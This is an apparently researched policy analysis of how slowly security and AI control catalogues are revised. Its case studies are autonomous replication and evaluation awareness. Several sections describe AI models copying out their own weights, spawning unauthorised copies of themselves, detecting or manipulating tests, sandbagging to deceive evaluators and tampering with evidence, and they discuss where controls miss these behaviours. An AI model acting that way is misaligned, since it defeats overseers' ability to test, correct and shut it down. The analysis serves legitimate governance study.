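ISO/IEC 27002 is the main international catalogue of security controls. Its publishers issued editions in June 2005, October 2013 and February 2022, which happen to be 100 months apart. The catalogue shrank from 133 controls to 114 and then to 93. The 2022 total fell because the editors merged 57 old controls into 24, not because they dropped subjects. They revised the rest and added 11, including ones on threat intelligence, cloud services and data masking.

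Organisations obtain certificates against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001, whose annex lists the same controls. Its new version appeared in October 2022, and certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to adopt it. Even then, they could exclude a control if they gave a reason. Thus 44 months could pass between the catalogue first addressing a threat, in February 2022, and every certified organisation having to consider the new control.

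PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle payment cards. The standard was at version 2.0 when *Cloud Computing Security in Business Information Systems* (2012) surveyed the guidance for cloud users. Version 3.2.1 was published in May 2018 and version 4.0 on 31 March 2022. Businesses could keep using version 3.2.1 for two years after version 4.0 was published. Of the 64 new requirements in version 4.0, 13 applied as soon as a business moved to it, and the other 51 were only good practice until 31 March 2025. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, clarified the wording and added no requirements.

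One advantage of future dates like these over NIST's baselines is that everyone knows when a new requirement will become binding. But they also fix a long delay in advance, so if attackers adopt a technique faster than expected, the publisher has to reopen the standard to bring the date forward.

The CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are a shorter list in order of priority. The Center issued version 7 in March 2018, version 7.1 in April 2019, version 8 in May 2021 and version 8.1 in June 2024, at intervals of 13, 25 and 37 months. Version 8 reorganised the 20 controls into 18 and reduced the detailed safeguards under them from 171 to 153, partly because so much computing had moved to the cloud and to people's homes. The Center also writes companion guides for particular technologies. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) cites one for version 7.1 on connected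 devices, so the Center could address a new technology without renumbering the list. Adoption is mostly voluntary, and new versions have no general effective date.

All three publishers work under quite different rules from NIST, but they also issue full editions years apart. The long intervals are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to US government procedure. Users may want long intervals because each new edition means rewriting policies, retraining assessors and paying for another audit.

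### How long controls for earlier technologies took

For older technologies, the first wide use or first major attack is often easier to date than the first demonstration, so most of the revision lags below are measured from one of those events. The cases have well-documented dates, so they probably over-represent famous attacks that publishers felt pressed to answer, and they can't give a reliable average.

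| Technology or attack | Starting point | First specific control | Months to text | In force | Months to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, SP 800-53 | August 2006 | April 2013 | 80 | June 2014, through FedRAMP | 94 |
| Cloud services, ISO/IEC 27002 | August 2006 | February 2022 | 186 | October 2025 | 230 |
| Theft of card data on payment pages, PCI DSS | September 2018 | March 2022 | 42 | March 2025 | 78 |
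| Forged tokens from stolen keys, SP 800-53 | November 2017 | November 2023 | 72 | Not by December 2026 | 109 so far |
| Tampered software updates, SP 800-53 | June 2017 | August 2009 | −94 | October 2021 for all baselines | 52 |

NIST named cloud computing among the reasons for Revision 4 almost seven years after Amazon began renting out virtual computers. A new enhancement in that revision, SA-9(5), let organisations restrict where an outside provider processes or stores their data, but NIST did not include it in any baseline. FedRAMP moved sooner, publishing a set of cloud requirements based on Revision 3 in January 2012. Agencies had until June 2014 to bring existing cloud services into line.

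Cloud customers had some controls to use in the meantime. The 2012 survey recommended Revision 3 as guidance for them, although NIST wrote that edition before it had any cloud-specific controls. SP 800-53 had covered outside service providers from the start. As Dempsey and colleagues explain, NIST deliberately keeps its controls technology-neutral and leaves the details of particular technologies to overlays. The 80 months therefore measure how long NIST took to address the cloud specifically, and overstate the time customers went without protection.

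ISO/IEC 27002 shows the same pattern over a longer period. Its publishers issued a separate cloud supplement, ISO/IEC 27017, in 2015, more than six years before the main catalogue included a cloud control.

The payment-page case starts with the theft of card details from British Airways customers, which the airline disclosed in September 2018. Attackers had altered a script on its website so that it copied what customers typed. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, published in March 2022, requires businesses to authorise the scripts on their payment pages and to detect changes to them. The lag of 42 months is the shortest positive one in the table. At that pace, the text of a control for an AI capability demonstrated in December 2026 would appear in June 2030.

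In November 2017, the security company CyberArk described how to forge login tokens with a stolen signing key, and intruders used forged tokens against US agencies in 2020. NIST acted with Release 5.1.1 within months of a further intrusion, but almost six years after the public demonstration, which shows that a publisher can respond quickly to an emergency after being slow to respond to a warning. Whether the catalogue had a gap is debatable, since an older control, SC-12, already required organisations to manage their cryptographic keys.

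Software supply chains are the exception because the control came before the attack. NIST added SA-12, "Supply Chain Protection", in 2009 and prescribed it for high-impact systems. In June 2017 attackers spread the destructive NotPetya program through updates to a Ukrainian accounting package. In Revision 5, NIST gave supply chains their own family of controls and included some of them in every baseline. Federal policy normally gives agencies a year to bring existing systems into line with a new NIST publication, so October 2021 is taken as the compliance date for Revision 5.

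Less than three months after NIST published that family, investigators disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies. SA-12, which had been in the catalogue for 11 years, covered supply chain protection but left organisations to choose their own safeguards, and the tampered updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. Organisations may therefore remain unprotected even when a change log shows a negative lag, meaning that the control was added before the attack.

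### Forced password changes

A catalogue can also keep a control for too long. For years, security lists recommended that organisations make everyone change their password every few months, on the theory that a password is more likely to leak the longer it is in use. NIST's identity guidance, SP 800-63, did so until 2017. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) recounts how NIST then reversed its position. Under the revised guidance, systems should no longer require scheduled password changes, but they must force a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password.

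NIST reasoned that users who expect to change a password soon tend to pick a weaker one and then alter it predictably, for instance by increasing a number at the end. An attacker who has the old password can try the same alterations.

NIST advised against routine password expiry in SP 800-63B in June 2017, but its control catalogue, SP 800-53, still required a maximum password lifetime in all three baselines of Revision 4. NIST removed that requirement 39 months later, in Revision 5 of September 2020. An agency that followed both documents in 2018 therefore had conflicting guidance. ISO/IEC 27002 called for regular password changes until February 2022. PCI DSS 4.0.1, published in 2024, still has a 90-day limit for accounts protected by a password alone, unless the business continuously analyses the security of those accounts.

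*Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) found seven organisations still recommending regular password changes, although research had found almost no security benefit. The paper raises the possibility that organisations simply want to be seen enforcing strong security. That seems plausible, because an auditor can check an expiry setting in seconds, and a manager who removes it may be blamed for the next breach. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) reports that many services still required periodic changes seven years after NIST reversed its advice. In 2025 NIST went from advising against mandatory periodic changes to prohibiting them.

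Judging by the logs, removal seems to get less attention than addition. NIST added 34 controls and withdrew seven in Revision 3, and in Revision 4 it added about three entries for each one it withdrew or merged. It announced no withdrawals with either of the later releases. For AI, this matters most where a control prescribes a particular test. If models learn to recognise that test, organisations could keep running it and recording passes for years, as they kept requiring regular password changes.

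## Revision records of public AI risk frameworks and AI control lists

NIST has put most of its work on AI into documents separate from SP 800-53, and other publishers have also written separate AI documents. Those that recommend safeguards have changed slowly, although a short AI document should be quicker to revise because the publisher doesn't have to touch a catalogue that organisations already use. The documents that change often are mostly lists of threats, which nobody has to comply with.

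### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's home page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* lists three main releases: version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile on 7 April 2026.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took 18 months to develop, with contributions from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks before the framework came out, after public comment had closed, so NIST had no chance to consult anyone about it. The framework didn't need rewriting, because its 72 subcategories each describe a general outcome rather than a specific safeguard. The subcategories are grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

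One subcategory, MEASURE 2.6, calls for regular evaluation of the safety risks that an organisation identified earlier, under the map function. An organisation that had not thought of autonomous replication could therefore complete every step of the framework without considering it.

Version 1.0 warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, which is the closest it comes to addressing evaluation awareness. This warning applies to any technology, and an organisation could respond by making its tests more realistic. NIST did not raise the possibility that a system might notice it is being tested.

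NIST published the Generative AI Profile exactly 18 months after version 1.0 of the framework and almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release. NIST identified 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confident false statements and help with making weapons, and matched suggested actions to the existing subcategories without changing the framework itself. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had given NIST 270 days to produce the document, and NIST published it on the last day. A presidential deadline seems to have helped with both the profile and Release 5.2.0 of the security catalogue.

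NIST is now revising version 1.0 itself. The April 2026 document on NIST's site is the concept note, although some vendors' blogs describe an "AI RMF 2.0" draft from that month. NIST updated its programme page on 30 September 2026 without mentioning a new version, so version 1.0 was still current 44 months after its release.

The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) records in its status notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This is the only publicly stated instruction for the framework's revision. It is unrelated to new capabilities, so a revision that did nothing else would not bring the framework any closer to current models. NIST calls the framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews, but in the 2023 text it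 expected a formal review with outside input only by 2028.

The next profile is also at an early stage. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST staff propose guidance for AI in ordinary computing and in the industrial control systems that run physical plant. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) gives examples such as optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions and alert a human supervisor. Such a requirement could limit the damage from an unforeseen failure. However, NIST still has to collect contributions from a community of interest and consult on drafts, so operators are unlikely to have a final text soon.

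### The SP 800-53 overlays for AI

NIST's overlays for AI would tell organisations much more precisely what to do. NIST is building them on SP 800-53 because it expects the controls for AI systems to largely resemble those for other software, which many organisations already have in place.

NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and initially aimed to issue a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, it instead issued an annotated outline and moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June (NIST, 2026). In May, staff were still drafting the methodology and the first overlay, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). By early December, NIST's project page listed no draft overlay, and its newest entry was the notice about the name change.

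Almost 16 months after the concept paper, organisations had an outline but still no overlay they could adopt. Release 5.2.0 took far less time, but it added only three entries, whereas an overlay covers dozens of controls.

The order of the volumes further delays coverage of the capabilities that matter most here. NIST plans an overview and then four overlays, for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, in that order. (The concept paper has five use cases, but NIST combined single agents and groups of agents in one volume.) The two examples in the predictive AI outline are software that forecasts when machinery will fail and software that screens job applications. Neither will copy itself to another computer, so NIST will have little reason to address replication in the first overlay.

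The later volumes should be more useful. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developers' overlay would draw on earlier guidance about securing model artefacts, including the weights, and about preventing misuse. The agent overlay would cover systems that make decisions and act with little human supervision. A request for information on agent security drew more than 500 responses, which gives NIST plenty of material for that overlay. NIST has to review those responses, however, and in January it made its target of finishing the series in 2027 conditional on "available resources".

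NIST's outline lists 11 sample controls and marks whether the overlay would alter each control's requirement, a parameter or the discussion. The overlay would alter the discussion in all 11, a parameter in one and the requirement in none. Because the discussion does not extend a control, edits like these would mostly help organisations interpret existing requirements. The sample is incomplete, and NIST also asked reviewers whether the overlay should include controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

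An overlay may do more through the controls it selects. NIST assumes that an organisation already has the Moderate baseline and then adds controls from outside it. One of the 11 samples is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which is meant to stop information from leaving a system and applies to model weights as much as to any other file. A longer list of candidates includes CA-8, the penetration testing control, which NIST otherwise prescribes only for High systems. The overlays are voluntary, but organisations that followed such an overlay would have to do more than before, even though NIST had not written a new control.

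NIST chooses the overlay's controls by matching SP 800-53 controls to the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The proposed layout labels each control with the identifier of a relevant attack, so readers can easily check why it was chosen. But a threat missing from the taxonomy will probably be missing from the overlay too, unless a reviewer notices the gap.

Reviewers did tell NIST that the preliminary draft of a related document, the Cyber AI Profile, needed more on agents. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In May 2026, NIST asked the reviewers whether to add a separate section, treat agents throughout the document or revise only selected parts. Consultation therefore identified the gap before the profile was final, but it also led to another round of consultation on how to fill it.

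### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems work, such as corrupting a model's training data or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will later read. NIST issues its taxonomy of these attacks in dated editions. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the first to 4 January 2024 and the second to 24 March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft of the third on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The second edition came less than 15 months after the first, but more than 20 months have passed since then without a final third edition.

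This is still a better record than that of NIST's other AI documents, and each edition has made substantive changes. For the second, NIST updated and restructured the material on generative AI. Vassilev, its lead author, also presented a new index that gives each attack an identifier, so that other documents could cite attacks precisely, as the overlay project does, and companies could build products that check compliance.

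Coverage can grow from one edition to the next, as it did for agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has a section of less than a page on the security of agents, and its index has one part for predictive AI and one for generative AI. The November 2026 draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. A reader who needed a detailed list of such attacks in the spring of 2025 therefore had to wait about 20 months for NIST's draft.

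More frequent editions would not necessarily add autonomous replication or evaluation awareness, because the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks and excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker. It would cover an intruder tricking an agent into copying itself, but not an agent copying itself while pursuing its own operator's task, since that case has no attacker. A model recognising a test is even further outside the taxonomy's scope. None of the 23 attack identifiers in the 2025 index is for either capability.

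The exclusion is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks and causes problems only when another publisher treats the taxonomy as a list of everything that can go wrong. NIST has begun to cover the excluded risks elsewhere. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document from NIST, NSA and CISA released in October, covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take.

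Dated editions also create extra work for documents that cite them. The overlay outline cites the 2025 edition by name, so the overlay will need new matching when the 2026 edition is final, or it will be published against an old list. Corrections can be delayed as well. In June 2025 NIST found an error on a page containing part of the index and announced on the publication's web page that it would correct the error in a future update or revision.

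### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how organisations manage AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern an organisation's use or development of AI. An annex lists 38 controls. Organisations can exclude a control if they justify doing so, as they can under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

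The controls are broad. For example, an organisation must have a process for assessing the effects of its AI systems and must define how it verifies and validates them. Such wording can remain applicable for several generations of models. It also allows an auditor to certify a developer whose impact assessment never considered replication, or whose validation consists of tests that the model recognises. This is possible because the auditor mainly checks that the organisation has a suitable process and follows it.

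ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due in 2028 at the latest. Meanwhile, ISO and IEC have added companion standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and was published in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. The assessment procedures for SP 800-53 also appeared after a similar delay.

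The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, has 243 controls in 18 domains. The Alliance built it on its existing catalogue for cloud services and added a domain for model security, so cloud providers could keep much of the work they had done for the earlier catalogue.

The Alliance maps its controls to nine categories of threat, which include data poisoning, model theft and loss of governance. Model theft is the most relevant to replication. Controls against it restrict who can reach the weights and where the weights can go, and a model trying to copy itself would have to get past them too. These controls will work against the model only if the organisation applies them to the model's own accounts and tools as well as to staff and outsiders. Once the model has copied itself elsewhere, they don't help the organisation find the copy or shut it down. None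 of the nine categories covers a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

The matrix is too new to have an informative revision record. The Alliance issued version 4 of its cloud catalogue in 2021, so a new AI edition may not appear every year.

### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes short lists of the most serious risks in a given kind of software. Volunteers write these lists, usually more quickly than formal standards bodies produce standards. The first Top 10 for applications built on large language models came out in August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT. OWASP made minor changes that October and published a new edition in November 2024.

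OWASP's list has exactly ten entries, so a new risk can get its own heading only if another risk loses one. The November 2024 edition added headings for the leaking of hidden instructions and for weaknesses in document retrieval. It dropped the heading "Model Theft" and moved part of that subject to an entry about excessive use of computing resources. OWASP may have had good reasons for this, since most ordinary business applications use somebody else's model, but the newer edition is less useful than the older one for anyone worried about weights leaving a developer's computers.

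OWASP covered agents in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it released in December 2025 according to Lumenova AI (2026), a vendor of AI governance software. The last entry, "Rogue Agents", concerns agents that depart from their intended purpose, and its examples include self-replication. In one scenario, an automation agent starts unauthorised copies of itself through the interfaces that organisations use to create computing resources. This is close to autonomous replication, except that the copies run on the organisation's own infrastructure and need not include the model's weights. Security teams could make this version much harder by limiting which accounts can create resources.

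Another OWASP document, on scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities, describes itself as a "living framework" whose list of agentic risks is expected to need updates. NIST uses almost the same phrase for the AI RMF, which has had no new version in nearly four years. A publisher's description of its document is therefore poor evidence of how often the document will change.

MITRE ATLAS is a public database of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, launched it in 2021 and updates it several times a year. *Enterprise Security in the Agentic AI Era*, an unofficial wiki, reports that the number of techniques rose from 66 to 84 in the first quarter of 2026. The wiki's dates may be imprecise, but a 27 per cent increase in a short period would be unusual for a control catalogue.

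MITRE can add to ATLAS this quickly partly because users do not have to change anything when it grows. For the same reason, an addition protects nobody until an organisation acts on it. ATLAS is also a list of bad things, the kind of list that Ranum expected to grow without end.

A search for replication in ATLAS returns a technique called "LLM Prompt Self-Replication", in which an attacker writes a prompt that causes a language model to repeat it in its output, so that it spreads to other models that read the output. This copies the prompt, not the model, so an organisation that counted the entry as coverage of autonomous replication would be making the same mistake as with AU-13(3) in SP 800-53.

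ATLAS and the OWASP language-model list were updated frequently, but the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes their treatment of agents as limited. Cisco sells security products and was introducing its own taxonomy, so it had an interest in finding gaps. It soon had to revise that taxonomy too. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a second version with a new category, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", containing three techniques and eight subtechniques. It also addressed the distinction between two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaking, which had proved difficult to apply. A new framework can include the latest threats, but it too becomes outdated, and it gives users another list to compare with the others.

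### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly covers both capabilities. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

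Signatories have to assess four risks for each of these models. One is loss of control, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Self-replication is listed as one possible source, which has support in a recital of the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, that mentions models making copies of themselves.

The chapter also contains safeguards relevant to replication. Signatories must protect model weights against insiders, and the chapter counts the model itself as a possible insider, whereas NIST's baselines assume no insider threat. The chapter suggests isolating the environment in which a model runs to make it harder for the model to copy out its own weights. If the model does so anyway and the breach is serious, the company must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days.

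The Code of Practice lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. Signatories must also try to minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. The Code prescribes no method for this, which fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues, but a company could therefore formally meet the requirement with a method that does not work.

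The Code could go further than NIST partly because it deals with the harm that a model might cause. It also has a small, specialised audience. Most of the organisations that use SP 800-53 have never held the weights of a frontier model, so a rule about models copying their own weights would make little sense to them.

The rules for revising the Code are less definite than those for reporting incidents. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval. The Code's drafters expected a review at least every two years, which would make the first due by July 2027. Signatories must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months. Companies therefore do much of the work of keeping up with new capabilities, and the AI Office has to judge whether they have done it well.

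### First mentions of the two capabilities

The table is based on each document's list of risks, attacks or controls, because someone choosing safeguards would look there. "Not named" means the capability is absent from that list, even if the text mentions it in passing elsewhere.

| Document and edition | Autonomous replication | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | Not named | Not named |
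| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Not named | Not named |
| NIST Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | Not named | Not named |
| OWASP Top 10 for language models, November 2024 | Not named | Not named |
| NIST attack taxonomy, March 2025 | Not named | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| AI Controls Matrix, July 2025 (threat categories) | Not named | Not named |
| MITRE ATLAS, late 2025 | Not named (self-copying prompts only) | Not named |
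| OWASP Top 10 for agents, December 2025 | December 2025, as an example | Not named |
| NIST overlay outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Not named | Not named |

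## Revision records of AI companies' safety frameworks

AI developers listed autonomous replication as a danger well before it appeared in public standards, which were slow to add new capabilities. Anthropic made it a reason for stronger safeguards in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The EU Code of Practice named it 22 months after Anthropic did. All three companies have since given it a lower status or removed it from their main lists.

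Company safety frameworks are meant to anticipate new capabilities. Announcing the latest rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not yet exist when the policy is written. The policy relied on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model passed a capability threshold. Writing a rule before the capability appears would make the revision lag zero or negative. For this approach to work, a company has to name the right capability, keep it on the list, notice when a model reaches it, and do what it promised.

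### Versions and intervals

The table rounds intervals to the nearest month.

| Framework and version | Date | Months since previous | Main change for capabilities named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 13 | Replication becomes a "checkpoint"; automated research added |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 5 | Automated research threshold split in two |
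| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 1 | More insiders excluded from a security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 9 | Rewrite; company plans separated from advice to the industry |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | About 1 each | Automated research threshold redefined twice |
| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | | Model autonomy tracked |
| OpenAI, updated | 15 April 2025 | 16 | Replication and sandbagging become research categories |
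| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | | Autonomy level describes self-copying |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | 9 | Autonomy level dropped |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 8 | Harmful manipulation added |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 7 | Tracked capability levels added |

Anthropic issued eight revisions in 1,023 days, or one every 128 days on average. This average slightly overstates how often the company made substantial changes, because four of the eight came within 134 days of version 3.0 and mostly adjusted it. The full rewrites were 13 and 16 months apart, still far less than the 89 months between NIST's last two full revisions of SP 800-53.

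The speed comes from a short approval process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Version 3.4 was apparently still current in mid-November 2026, when Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) found that the newest item on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

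Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after first defining them. In a conventional catalogue those 20 months would count as revision lag, but Anthropic could use them to prepare because it had written the rule before judging that any of its models needed the safeguards.

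### Autonomous replication at Anthropic

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that showed enough ability at "autonomous replication and adaptation" would automatically have required ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous capabilities in general. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but reaching the checkpoint would not in itself require those safeguards.

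Anthropic acknowledged that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and said it now believed that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3. This is a reasonable conclusion to reach after a year. A model that can copy files to a rented server might still be easy to find and switch off, and safeguards designed mainly against theft and misuse might not suit it. But the changelog cites no test result or threat analysis for the change of view, so an outsider can't tell how much evidence supported it. The quoted wording also implies that some higher level of replication would justify ASL-3, yet Anthropic did not replace the old threshold with a higher one.

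By version 3.4, Anthropic's framework has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None of them mentions replication. The closest is the misalignment threshold, which covers systems with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive people. A model that copied itself out of the company might well meet this threshold, but a model could also meet it without ever trying to copy itself. Readers now have to infer from this broader category whether Anthropic has a safeguard for replication.

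Anthropic's safety policy addresses evaluation awareness without adding a new test. Its plan for the misalignment threshold warns that the company can make no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The policy also asks for outside reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and it recommends that developers at the automated research threshold consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. These passages make the company and its reviewers treat test results as evidence that could be wrong, which none of the NIST documents on AI had done.

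### Why Anthropic gave up preset tests and lists

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Previously, the policy specified evaluations in advance, and the board had to approve them. Anthropic said it made the change because preset tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one.

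The first year under the old rules shows the difficulty. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
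- Its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold buffer of further scaling.

The company judged that none of the lapses had made its models appreciably less safe. The second lapse is the most instructive for catalogues. A team had to choose between the test the document named and a better one, and it ran the better one, as most people would want. An assessor who checked only whether the company had run the listed tasks would have marked it down for using the better test.

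Version 2.0 also made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and version 3.0 went further. Appendix B of the current text states that Anthropic has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels. Anthropic prefers to set out what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk from its systems and which actors that argument should cover, an approach close to a safety case.

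Anthropic still uses the ASLs to describe the protections it maintains for existing models, and it promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them. In October 2024 it also published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 security measures under 17 headings, and much of it resembles SP 800-53. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and only with a colleague's approval. Computers would run only approved software. Decoys, including fake model weights, would reveal intruders. A list was still useful for protections that the company understood well enough to build, but the company could not write one for models several generations away. It had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

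An argument is more flexible than a list but harder to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, though none yet has that power over Anthropic.

### The automated research threshold

In the same revision that demoted replication, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI development, out of concern that they could bring new capabilities faster than anyone can evaluate them. This may be the most important capability for anyone maintaining a list of controls, because it would make the others arrive closer together.

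Anthropic then redefined the threshold four times in 21 months. Version 2.1 split it in two, with one level for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating the pace of scaling. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified the former. In version 3.4, Anthropic excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI tools, because the acceleration from AI would only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

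The current threshold has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and double the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three model generations. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely.

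"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress would have to reach a factor of 81, not twice 9, or 18.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that the threshold definitions have gone from simple statements to more detailed ones (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). The safeguards, by contrast, went from detailed lists to general arguments. The extra detail has not made the threshold easy to apply. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that the version then in force had been reached required more subjective judgements than it would like.

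Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold came into question that autumn. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, checked the claim with access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. With the baseline in Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with the 81-fold progress required. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to base a decision on that difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both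 METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

METR had already criticised the company's previous report on the same subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. A company can therefore include a threshold in its framework but look for the wrong sign when assessing it.

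On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model.

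Deciding on expectations lets a company act before benchmark trends show faster progress. By the time they do, as Zinner points out, the research behind it is already finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

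Press reports can't supply the missing information. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The policy's threshold sounds similar, but it uses a different baseline and also depends on whether AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

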